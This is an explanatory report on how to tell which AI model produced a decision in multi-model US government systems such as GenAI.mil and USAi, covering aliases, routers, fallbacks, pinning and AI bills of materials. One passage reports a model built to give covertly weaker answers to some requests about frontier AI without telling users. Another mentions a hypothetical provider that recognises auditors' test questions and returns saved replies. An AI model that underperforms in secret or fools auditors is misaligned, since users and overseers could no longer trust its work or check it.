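# Attributing decisions to specific models in multi-model government AI systems

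## What has to be identified when a government system uses several AI models?

A multi-model AI system is software that uses more than one AI model, often from different companies, with people or other software choosing which model handles each request. The US government opened two large platforms of this kind in the second half of 2025, one for civilian agencies and one for the military. When such a system produces a wrong or disputed output, attribution means identifying which model and version produced it and how the request reached that model. Developers need this information to repair faults, auditors to check services, and courts to weigh complaints. Attribution is difficult because the model name on a user's screen may cover several different models, or one model that its supplier changes from month to month.

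### An invented case and its parts

In this invented case, a benefits office receives a disability claim with forty pages of scanned medical records. One model extracts the text from the scans. A router then sends the claim to either a small, cheap model or a large, expensive one, which assesses it and drafts a decision. A filter model checks the draft. A caseworker reads and signs it, and the claimant receives a denial letter. A contractor assembled the whole system and runs the service through which every request passes.

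*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, puts benefits triage in the third of its four risk tiers. It requires "full traceability" in the top tier, which covers decisions with legal consequences and services for vulnerable groups. A denied disability claim arguably belongs in the top tier.

Each model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. A snapshot is a version of a model whose weights do not change. An alias is a model name that a supplier can point to a new snapshot. Product names can work the same way. According to a source in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), ChatGPT Mil ran on version 5.4 Terra of OpenAI's model when it launched on the Pentagon's AI portal, with GPT-5.6 Terra soon to follow. A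 record that named only ChatGPT Mil would therefore not identify the snapshot used.

Two cryptographic tools help identify a snapshot precisely. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

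A model's output depends on its system prompt as well as its weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. USAi's *API Documentation*, the technical manual for the platform that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for federal agencies, includes several of the instructions for USAi's chat tool. One line says that the model is "not an expert in government policies", law or health, and should give only general guidance. In the benefits case, the system prompt would contain the eligibility rules, and changing one sentence could turn an approval into a denial even if the weights stayed the same.

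A system may also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the request, so that the model can draw on, say, the current benefits manual. This usually involves another model, called an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning so that software can match a question to passages with a similar meaning. Retrieval gives the main model text to work from, but that model can still draw on information stored in its weights. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a set of Defense Department training slides, therefore overstates the effect of retrieval when it describes it as restricting the AI to the text of the uploaded documents, though it also warns users to check citations against the original document.

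The remaining terms concern the traffic between models:

- A router is software, often itself a model, that decides which model handles a request.
- A gateway is the service through which an agency's requests pass on their way to several suppliers' models. USAi describes its own programming interface as a "single point of access".
- A fallback is a model that takes over when the first choice fails, refuses or has too much traffic.
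- An agent is software in which a model works through a task in several steps and calls on tools or data sources as it goes. One agent in Olness's slides would read a contractor's technical proposal, query a Pentagon database for that contractor's record of part failures, and merge the two into a single risk report.
- An integrator is a contractor that builds a government system out of other companies' models. In the benefits case the integrator also runs the gateway.

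When a system falls back to another model, the safeguards can change too. USAi applies a Microsoft content filter to the OpenAI and xAI models it offers, and the filter returns an error when it detects harmful content, including self-harm. For models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, USAi adds no filter beyond the supplier's own. A psychiatric record could plausibly trigger the Microsoft filter. If the integrator had written a rule that retries blocked requests on an Anthropic model, that model would process the claim under different safeguards, and the caseworker might see only a finished draft.

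### GenAI.mil and USAi

The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini for Government as its first product, according to the launch notice from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). In April 2026 the department added Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026), so the portal had several models even while Google was its only supplier. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's model for federal users, joined on August 31, 2026. All three products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data.

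Official counts of GenAI.mil's users disagree. The Grok announcement of August 31, as summarized by the trade outlet MeriTalk, gave more than 1.7 million unique users since launch, out of a workforce of more than 3 million. Three weeks later James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the same 1.7 million and put near-daily users at about half a million, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure from a top Pentagon official that exceeds Mazol's total since launch. Mazol may have repeated an outdated August number, or the two officials may have counted different things. On either count, more than half the workforce has used the portal. Users have also built 100,000 agents there by one official's figure from earlier in 2026, and "hundreds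 of thousands" within six months of launch according to CDAO (2026). Mazol said the department would also extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

USAi is the civilian counterpart. It opened in August 2025 as a free way for agencies to try out models, and a GSA official told FedScoop at the time that GSA would be a "curator of sorts" of what it offered. GSA began charging for it in September 2026. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) quotes Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, on a shift from several small pilots to broader "operational use". Palmer also said that he was standardizing telemetry, the data that software records about its own operation. The platform's manual lists 27 language models: ten from Anthropic, ten from OpenAI, three each from Google and xAI, and one from Meta. The selection varies by customer agency.

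Agencies can also get access to AI models outside USAi. GSA's purchasing page, *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's current term for AI), offers them Claude Enterprise, ChatGPT Enterprise and several rival products under separate agreements. An agency's report that it "used Claude" therefore doesn't identify which route its request took.

On both platforms, users choose the supplier. A defense official in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work, and wanted colleagues to be able to pick the one they preferred for each task. Lopez, in the Pentagon news service article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggests that staff can get "a first, second and third opinion". USAi's chat tool also lets users choose a model, or run one prompt through several models to compare the answers.

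Less is public about what happens after that choice. Grok for Government has three reasoning modes (auto, fast and expert). The Pentagon's description does not make clear whether "auto" switches between models or only changes how long a single model works on a question. If it switches, GenAI.mil contains a router that chooses the model for the user.

With USAi's programming interface, the author of the calling program chooses the model, because every request has to name a model ID, such as gemini-3.5-flash. A caseworker who uses the finished program may never see the ID. The author can also put a router in front of the interface to fill in the ID automatically, as the integrator does in the benefits case. There is no public evidence that USAi or GenAI.mil moves requests from one supplier to another on its own, so any routers in civilian agencies are probably in the applications that agencies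 and integrators build on top of USAi.

### Which model ran, which model caused the result, and who answers for it

The question "which AI did this?" can mean any of three things, and the answers can be very different, as the benefits case shows. Suppose a doctor wrote that the claimant was "unable to stand for more than ten minutes", and the extraction model produced "able to stand". The router picked the small model, which drafted a denial that was sound given the text it received. The filter model flagged no problems in the draft.

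One thing to identify is which model ran. For the denial itself, it was the small model. In this report, "attribution" on its own means identifying which model ran, without assigning blame.

Identifying which model caused the result depends on what would have happened if a model had behaved differently, which a list of the models that ran doesn't show. Most people would say the extraction model was the cause, but this is debatable because a better filter would have compared the draft with the scans, and the large model might have detected that the altered sentence conflicted with the rest of the file.

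The legally answerable party may be the office that issued the decision or the caseworker who signed it, rather than anyone who built or ran a model. Existing guidance tends to assign responsibility this way, without referring to models. Olness's slides leave "full accountability" for engineering and acquisition decisions with the human user, and CDDO requires a single named owner for every AI service. These rules are internal guidance, and a court applying a statute or a contract may assign responsibility differently.

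Such a rule works even when nobody knows which model ran, but it doesn't help the office fix the problem. If the extraction model misreads doctors' notes, other claimants have received bad denials too, and the office can find them only by knowing which claims that model handled. Investigators also need to know which model ran to test what caused an error. The natural test is replay, which means running a recorded request again to see whether a given model produces the same output, and they can't do this without knowing which model to use.

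### What a full answer to "which model ran?" contains

"The small model" is where an answer starts. CDDO's guidance separates five kinds of change that can alter how a service behaves: an edit to the prompt or configuration, retraining, a new version of the department's own model, a change of model by the supplier, and an update to the documents that retrieval draws on. Any of them can happen while the other four stand still, so a record of one cannot stand in for the rest. For a single step in the benefits case, the small model's assessment, a full answer would look like this (all the values are invented):

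| Item | What it establishes | In the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact weights, ideally with a hash | The small model's March 3 version |
| Settings | How the model generated its text | Temperature 0.2, at most 800 tokens |
| Prompt version | The standing instructions in force | Eligibility instructions, revision 14 |
| Retrieved material | What the model had in front of it besides the claim | Two pages of the benefits manual, as they read that day |
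| Routing path | The ordered list of models and tools that handled the request, with the choices made between them | Extraction model, router (chose "small"), small model, filter model |
| Time | When the step ran | June 9, 10:42 a.m. |
| Operator | Who ran the model, and on whose machines | A cloud company's servers, behind the integrator's gateway |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. When the temperature is above zero, the same snapshot can give different answers to the same input, so a replay that differs from the original does not by itself prove that a different model was used.

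The operator matters because the company that trained a model often does not run it. USAi reaches its models through Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. When an agency sends a request to Grok through USAi, xAI developed the model, Microsoft supplies the content filter, GSA operates the gateway and the agency is the customer. Each of the four may hold a different part of the record.

Everything in the table also has to be identified for the extraction model, the filter model, and the router if it is a model, so one denial letter could require four sets of these facts.

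Ordinary records cover only a fraction of what has to be identified. The sample reply in USAi's manual includes a model name, a time and a token count. It has no field for a snapshot, and the manual does not state whether a name like gemini-3.5-flash is an alias. USAi's privacy notice lists "models requested" among the usage data collected, but the requested model may not be the one that answered. The name can also differ between request and reply. In the manual's embedding example, the request uses cohere_english_v3 and the reply uses cohere.embed-english-v3. A script comparing the two strings would report a mismatch, even though they clearly refer to the same model.

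CDDO's remedy is a model registry, a central record of versions and their owners, together with a rule of "no silent updates". For a service with one model, a complete registry and the time of the request would be enough to identify the snapshot. The benefits office had a small and a large model in service on June 9. Its registry would list both, so only a record of that claim could show which one the router picked.

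## How does the identity of the model get lost?

An agency can lose track of a model in two ways. The supplier may change which model a name refers to while the agency keeps using that name, or software between the agency and the supplier may send a request to a different model from the one the caller intended. Both usually result from ordinary features, openly documented by suppliers, that save money or keep a service running.

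### Names that outlast their models

In the simplest case, the provider points an alias to a new version of the model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the name chat-latest to a new snapshot on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A program that requested chat-latest from September to the end of November would have used three snapshots without any change to its code. The entries don't name the snapshots, so even a developer who recorded the exact time of every request could tell only which two updates it fell between. OpenAI recommends models other than chat-latest for production use, but it also updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name on May 28, 2026, in both ChatGPT and the API.

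A short model name can be an alias or a fixed snapshot, and its spelling doesn't show which. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two releases. An auditor with an old log needs to know the naming rules and, for an alias, when it switched snapshots. That date can be hard to find. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked when gpt-4o began pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. One reply listed the snapshot each alias pointed to but didn't give the date of the change.

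Even customers who chose a dated snapshot of a model have to change models when it is retired. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired the May 2024 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o in Azure, its cloud. In Azure Government, the separate cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft upgraded pay-as-you-go deployments (customers' own named installations) of that snapshot to GPT-4.1 wherever a matching offering existed. In the commercial cloud, it moved standard deployments of the snapshot to GPT-5.1. An agency and its contractor could therefore have started with the same model in two clouds and ended up with different ones. The day of the switch is also uncertain because Microsoft upgrades region by region. In a notice reproduced in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, Microsoft promised commercial customers the upgrade "during the weeks prior to retirement".

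A deployment's name stays the same when the model underneath changes, and it may be the only name in the log. Zairi (2026), in *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name*, compared two of Azure's programming interfaces. The older one returned the dated snapshot name, gpt-5-2025-08-07, while the newer one, the Responses API, returned the name of the customer's deployment, gpt-5-01. A Microsoft moderator replied that this was by design, so that customers' software would keep working when the model changed.

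In documentation from June 2026, Microsoft contradicts the moderator, stating that the field always returns the model that handled the request. The sample output supports this only for Microsoft's router. The other deployments in the sample have the same names as their models, so the output would be the same whether the field returned the deployment name or the model name. An agency could check by giving a test deployment a name unrelated to its model and seeing which name the field returns.

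### Changes around unchanged weights

Even a true snapshot of a model fixes only its weights. Anthropic warns that the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers (small models that screen requests and answers) can change while the weights stay the same, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior.

The differences aren't always minor. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. If the benefits office had used GPT-6 Luna to read scanned records that week, pages read before and after the fix would carry the same model name. For generally available models in Azure Government, Microsoft promises fixed weights and says that security patches don't affect outputs. That promise may not cover a repair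 like OpenAI's, which wasn't a security patch.

A supplier can also weaken a model on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in its safety documentation that the model would deliberately give less effective answers to some requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it apologized and made the restriction visible within about a day of the release. No other model answered these requests, so a log naming Claude Fable 5 would have been accurate but would have omitted the reason for a poor answer.

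Compression is harder to classify. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its outputs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat an undisclosed quantized version as model substitution, along with smaller models and differently trained variants. They note that a provider may have an innocent motive, such as moving requests to a less busy variant.

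An open-weight model can run differently under the same name, because any company may host it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) classifies 36 services that offered one of two such models through the marketplace OpenRouter. Ten of them used roughly 4-bit weights, inserted their own system prompt, or ignored the temperature that the customer had set. Much of this information came from the hosts' own documentation, so it isn't evidence of deceit, and it doesn't show that anyone has secretly compressed a model for a government. But a record that names the model and not the host is incomplete. Statistical tests on outputs can sometimes detect a substituted model.

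### How a router decides

A router has to estimate, before the large model has seen the claim, how much better its answer would be and whether the improvement is worth the price. Suppose that for a request x the router predicts a quality q for each model, and that each model has a cost c. A standard rule is to pick the model with the highest value of

q(x) − λ × c(x)

where λ (lambda) is the amount of quality the operator will give up to save one unit of money. With only two models, this becomes a score and a threshold. The router picks the large model if

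s(x) ≥ τ, where s(x) = q_large(x) − q_small(x) and τ = λ × (c_large − c_small).

For one claim, the router might predict a 93% chance of an acceptable draft from the large model and 88% from the small one, so the score is 0.05. The large model costs 4 cents and the small one half a cent. If λ is 0.01 for each cent of cost, the threshold is 0.035 and the claim goes to the large model. If a manager doubles λ to cut the bill, the threshold rises to 0.07 and the same claim goes to the small model, although neither the claim nor the models have changed.

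Research systems established the two common designs for dividing work between models. FrugalGPT, from Stanford in 2023, used a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over if a scoring model rates the answer too low. RouteLLM, from a Berkeley-led group in 2024, chose between a strong and a weak model before either had answered, so only one answered each request. When a cascade escalates a claim, two models answer it, and a log that keeps only the final draft omits the first model.

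Microsoft sells a router, which it describes as a lightweight model, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, that reads the whole request, including the system prompt and earlier conversation. The router estimates how hard the request is and which model in its pool would do best. Customers choose between three modes. Quality mode ignores cost, which amounts to setting λ to zero. Cost mode strongly favors cheap models, and Balanced mode, the default, lies in between. The documentation doesn't include the formula.

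The pool of models changes as well. Microsoft's catalog page for *model-router* lists 43 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, under a router version dated November 18, 2025. One of the 43 dates from October 26, 2026. An earlier Microsoft guide listed 18 models for the same version. Recording the router's version therefore doesn't establish which models it could have chosen. If customers restrict the router to a subset, new models stay out until someone adds them.

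The reply includes the name of the model that the router picked. In Microsoft's sample the name is gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, a dated snapshot, which is better than what many services provide. InfoQ (2026) therefore calls the router's decisions "auditable after the fact", but an auditor can see only which model was chosen, not why. The sample contains no score, routing mode or list of the models considered, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the router sent the claim to the small model because the claim looked easy or because someone had switched to Cost mode. Recorded settings can also mislead, because the router ignores the temperature in the request if it picks one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models.

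The router's catalog entry lists no Azure Government regions. An agency that has to stay in that cloud would probably need a router from its integrator, and the integrator would decide which records to keep.

### Fallbacks, stored answers and agents

If a model has a temporary problem, Microsoft's router redirects the request to the next most suitable one without involving the customer's software. Gateways offer the same service. Cloudflare's gateway shows which model answered with a step number in the reply's header: 0 for the first model on the customer's list, 1 for the second, and so on. The number can't identify the model later unless someone also kept the list as it stood that day.

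Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes in unusual detail how a customer can have a second model take over when a safety classifier blocks a request. The reply names the model that answered, marks the handover between models, gives the category of the refusal if there is one, and lists every attempt. For about an hour after a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model. Those replies have no handover mark, so software that looks only for the mark will miss them, but the list of attempts still shows that a fallback model answered.

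As with USAi's content filter, the trigger could be something in a claimant's medical records. Anthropic says its checks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results.

Which model serves as the fallback also changes over time. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback at Fable 5's launch. By August, Anthropic was describing Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. Customers can name the fallback models themselves or accept Anthropic's default, which leaves the choice to the company.

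The data is of little use if the customer's software logs the wrong field. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a related problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer. Evaluators of Fable 5 had to search the logs to separate its work from Opus 4.8's. Inspect, the testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now records which model produced each output. It also warns users that Anthropic's built-in fallback doesn't work through Amazon's Bedrock service or Microsoft's cloud. Agencies that use Claude through those services depend on fallback code in their own or their integrator's software.

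A gateway can save the reply to a common question, such as which documents a claimant must bring, and return it to the next person who asks without running a model. If the alias switches to a new snapshot in between, anyone who identifies the model by the time of the request will attribute the old snapshot's reply to the new one. Cai and colleagues discuss stored answers only as a hypothetical trick, in which a provider recognizes an auditor's test questions and returns saved replies from the genuine model. Prompt caching, which OpenAI and Microsoft both offer, saves work on the repeated part of the input, but a model still writes a new answer.

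Agents create more opportunities for the model's identity to get lost. OpenAI lets GPT-6.1 Sol delegate parts of a job to subagents within a single request, but doesn't specify in the changelog entry which model the subagents use. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a classifier blocks one of several Claude agents working together, only that agent moves to the fallback model. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 may therefore both contribute to the same report. An agent can also call another company's product whose underlying model is undisclosed.

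### The disputed claim without a record

Suppose the benefits office decided 1,000 claims in June. The small model handled 700, the large one 280 and a fallback 20. The office can know these totals without knowing which model handled each claim, because bills and monitoring tools show traffic by model. Suppose also that the integrator requested the small model by an alias, that the alias moved to a new snapshot at the end of June 15, and that the work was spread evenly over the month.

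| Model | June 1–15 | June 16–30 | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, March 3 snapshot | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| Small, new snapshot | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| Large | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Fallback | 10 | 10 | 20 |

These figures give a 70% chance that the small model's March 3 snapshot drafted the disputed June 9 denial, a 28% chance that the large model did and a 2% chance that the fallback did. If nobody knows when the alias moved, the 70% covers two snapshots, and the office can't tell which is more likely.

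More information about the claim can make the estimate worse. The claimant sent forty pages of records, and routers tend to send harder material to larger models. Suppose that 60% of the large model's claims run to more than thirty pages, compared with 10% of the small model's and 50% of the fallback's. Multiplying each share by that model's starting probability gives 0.168 for the large model, 0.070 for the small one and 0.010 for the fallback. Dividing these by their total gives 68%, 28% and 4%. The office would wrongly conclude that the large model probably drafted the denial, when the router had picked the small one. The calculation is correct for long claims in general, but this claim was an exception.

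Replay wouldn't rescue the office either. If it sent the claim to the small model's alias in July, the new snapshot would answer.

The missing records also make mistakes more work to correct. If the new snapshot misjudged back injuries, the office would want to reopen the 350 claims it handled. Without a record for each request, staff would have to reopen all 500 claims from the second half of June, including 150 that the snapshot did not handle.

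### Who can prevent the loss, and what pinning costs

Pinning means requesting one dated snapshot and refusing automatic upgrades. It would have prevented the confusion over the alias in June, but not the confusion over routing. Preventing that requires saving the model name for each request. Some losses are beyond the agency's control unless a contract obliges the supplier to help.

| Cause | What the agency or integrator can do | What only the supplier can do |
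|---|---|---|
| Moving alias | Request a dated snapshot | Publish the date and target of each move |
| Retirement | Test and choose a replacement before the deadline | Keep the old weights available |
| Routing | Fix the list of eligible models and save the name in each reply | Disclose the score behind the choice |
| Fallback | Name the fallback models and log every attempt | Report its own switches in the reply |
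| Compression | Choose a host that states its precision, or host open weights itself | Disclose the precision of a closed model |
| Stored answers | Turn storage off, or save the original model's name with each answer | Disclose any storage on its side |
| Prompts and filters | Keep dated versions of its own | Announce changes to hidden prompts, classifiers and sampling |
| Agents | Log each call that its own agents make | Identify the models behind subagents that it runs |

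The main drawback of pinning is that somebody has to manage each model's retirement. Microsoft explains that in Azure Government, a deployment that has opted out of upgrades stops working when its model retires. Models normally retire 18 months after their commercial launch, and Microsoft makes the replacement available in the government cloud only about 30 days before retirement. Customers can test it earlier in the commercial cloud, but a benefits office may not be allowed to send real medical records there, and would then have only about a month to check the new model on real claims. An office that accepts automatic upgrades has the same month to prepare, but its service keeps running if it misses the deadline.

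Suppliers also set shutdown dates for models on their own services. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance problems. Several GPT-5 snapshots from August 2025 shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after release. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, one affected customer who used a pinned GPT-5 mini snapshot for large volumes of cheap classification worried that the suggested replacement would cost considerably more.

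Pinning a single model also gives up the savings from routing and the protection of a fallback. Microsoft recommends using the router for general traffic and direct deployments for work that compliance rules govern. Benefits decisions fall into the second group. The office could pin both of its models and write its own simple routing rule, such as a page limit. This would cost more than a trained router if it sent easy claims to the large model, but anyone could work out afterward which model a given claim should have gone to.

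Pinning keeps replay possible only while somebody still serves the snapshot. Azure retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, but OpenAI scheduled the shutdown on its own service for October 23. For almost seven months, an investigator with a dated record from Azure could have rerun a request on OpenAI's service, though with different filters and serving software. After a shutdown, OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using an old model. Without that access, the agency can no longer test the snapshot, even if its log identifies it exactly.

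## What does a bill of materials for AI reveal, and what does it leave out?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. An AI SBOM, sometimes called an AIBOM, also lists models and datasets. For the benefits office, it would list every model that could have drafted the June 9 denial, but not which one did, because the integrator writes the SBOM when building or updating the system, before the claim arrives.

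### What SBOMs are for

Security teams use software bills of materials (SBOMs) mainly to find vulnerable components. Most programs include code written by others, which often depends on other code in turn. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, an organization with SBOMs can search them for that library instead of asking every supplier whether its software contains it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organizations issued the current baseline on July 29, 2026, replacing a US list from 2021. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author and date. The other eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, license, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The component list is meant to be thorough enough that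 if a newly reported vulnerability affects an unlisted component, the customer can conclude the software is safe from that flaw.

The version, identifiers and hash would help identify a snapshot. CISA also expects a new SBOM with each new version, and wants authors to say when they don't know something or are withholding it. The baseline does not legally require any of this.

CISA added no fields for AI. It considers AI to be software, so the 17 fields apply, and says other information may also be useful, such as model cards (publishers' summaries of a model's purpose, test results and limits). It also left cloud services largely for future work. Cloud software changes so often that producing an SBOM for every change might overwhelm both the software's producer and its operator, although CISA thinks automated distribution through an API could help. A hosted model behind an alias is both AI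 and a cloud service, so the baseline is least specific about the kind of component that matters most for attributing decisions.

### The G7 list for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which includes CISA and its counterparts in the other six countries, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It lists 50 elements, in seven clusters, that supplement an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM). The agencies describe the elements as "not mandatory", despite the word "Minimum" in the title.

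| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Use in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM's author, version, signature and date | Shows how old the list is and who wrote it |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's components, version, data flow and last update | Gives the candidate models and the connections between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, hash, description, training and license | Identifies each candidate |
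| Dataset properties | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and hash of datasets | May help explain an error |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware | May show where a model runs |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities | May reveal filters on inputs and outputs |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, uptime, throughput and load balancing | May give traffic totals |

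Six pieces of information in the list are directly relevant to attribution. The model identifier is a string that software can look up in a database, which makes it more dependable than a name that two companies might both use. The model version distinguishes one release from the next. For the small model, it could be the March 3 snapshot. The hash identifies the exact file of weights that the entry describes. Authors can enter "unknown" for the version if the producer doesn't provide one, and for the hash if they have no access to the file.

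Lineage, the record of which models a model descends from, has no element of its own and belongs in the model description, along with the model's abilities and limitations. A producer might have fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on narrower data) or trained a new model on an older one's outputs. Either way, the new model may have inherited the older one's faults.

The data flow element describes how information moves between components, including calls to outside services and communication between agents. It comes closest to a routing path, but it covers all the routes a request could take rather than the one a particular request took. In the benefits system, the description would show one connection from the router to the small model and another to the large one.

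A model's timestamp records its most recent update, but the working group also accepts the official release date. If a supplier releases a model in March and updates it in June, two authors could both follow the guidance and enter different months. A separate timestamp records the latest update to any part of the system.

The bill of materials has no element for the system prompt or for the rules a router follows. The working group considered an element for how independently a system makes decisions but left it out, partly because countries may handle this differently.

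### Two formats for the same information

Most SBOMs use either SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, or CycloneDX, which comes from the software security foundation OWASP. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX version 1.7. SPDX records most connections as separate, named relationships between items, while CycloneDX puts more of the information inside each component's entry.

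| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An "AIPackage" with a name, version and download location | A component of type "machine-learning-model" |
| Parent model | A separate item, linked by the relationship "descendantOf" | An entry under "ancestors" in the model's pedigree |
| Training data | A separate item, linked by "trainedOn" | A reference in the model card |
| Remote service | No dedicated profile until version 3.1 | An entry under "services" |

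The last row matters most for hosted models. The nearest fit in SPDX's *RelationshipType* is probably "hasProvidedDependency", for something that a program needs but that doesn't come with it. On January 26, 2026, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1, which has a profile for online services, and warned that features could still change. CycloneDX already supports entries for services, which it defines as external APIs that the software "may call". An entry can include the service's address, whether it requires a login, and what kinds of data flow in each direction.

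Ecma International's *Overview* lists machine-learning and software-as-a-service bills of materials as separate types. A hosted model fits both, so the integrator would need to describe the model as a component and its supplier's API as a service, and link the two.

CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a worked example of a speech model and its parent. Suppose that the benefits integrator made its extraction model by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Following the same pattern, its entry might look like this, with an invented hash cut short:

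```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "claims-extraction",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..." }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "open-document-reader",
      "version": "1.0"
    }]
  }
}
```

Neither format guarantees that authors will fill in this much. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile cover only licenses. Each AI package needs one license that its author declared and one that the SBOM's author concluded was correct. A file could satisfy those rules without listing a hash or a parent model. The short example from the SPDX AI Working Group includes a model's energy use but no hash.

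### Which model handled the disputed claim?

Here is a short AI SBOM for the whole benefits system, as the integrator might have issued it on June 1. All the values are invented.

| Component | Version | Hash | Parent model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction model | 2.1 | 9f2c... | open-document-reader 1.0 | Integrator's servers |
| Router | 5 | 41be... | None | Integrator's gateway |
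| Small model | March 3 snapshot | Unknown | Unknown | Cloud company A |
| Large model | January 20 snapshot | Unknown | Unknown | Cloud company A |
| Fallback model | February 11 snapshot | Unknown | Unknown | Cloud company B |
| Filter model | 1.4 | c07d... | None | Integrator's servers |

*Data flow: scans → extraction model → router → small, large or fallback model → filter model → caseworker.*

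The office can use this list to answer part of its question about the denial. Every claim passes through the extraction model and the filter model, so the listed versions of those two presumably handled this claim. Any of three models could have written the draft, and the list contains no evidence favoring one over the others. Hashes would identify the three models more precisely but would not rule any of them out.

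The office could learn more from its invoices, which implied a 70% chance that the small model's March 3 snapshot drafted the denial. An AI SBOM with the G7's performance indicators might include similar traffic figures, but they would still be totals. To identify the model, the office would need a run-time log of this claim.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Santos, 2026) proposes extending bills of materials to run time, using software agents to reconstruct a program's environment, watch for changes in its dependencies while it runs, and assess which vulnerabilities matter. In tests on analytical workloads, the system captured run-time dependencies better than established tools did, with little extra computing. In the benefits system, a monitor of this kind could detect that the gateway had called a cloud company's API, but it would still depend on the name in the supplier's reply to identify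 which snapshot produced the answer.

### Entries that are missing or out of date

The three "unknown" hashes in the sample are typical of hosted models. The supplier keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's, so the integrator can't compute a hash and has to copy whatever version name the supplier provides. An outsider can sometimes check an ordinary program's bill of materials against the product. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes JBomAudit, a tool that compares a Java program's SBOM with its compiled code. A customer who reaches a model only through an API can't do this kind of check, because they have no copy of the model to compare with the list.

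A signature on the SBOM doesn't guarantee that its contents are correct, because the author may have signed a mistake. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate problems, outside the scope of its baseline. Suppliers can also sign the model files, but this helps only people who have the files.

CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information is also less useful when several companies are involved. If the small model's supplier refuses to identify the parent model, the integrator can truthfully enter "unknown". The benefits office can't tell from that entry that the supplier is withholding the parent model's name.

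The sample AI SBOM leaves out prompts and routing rules, although both formats can record them. SPDX has a relationship called "configures", and CycloneDX can list configurations, so the integrator could include revision 14 of the eligibility instructions with a hash. But the G7 list doesn't include them, and CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code. If a manager changed the router's cost setting so that it sent more claims to the small model, the sample AI SBOM would stay the same.

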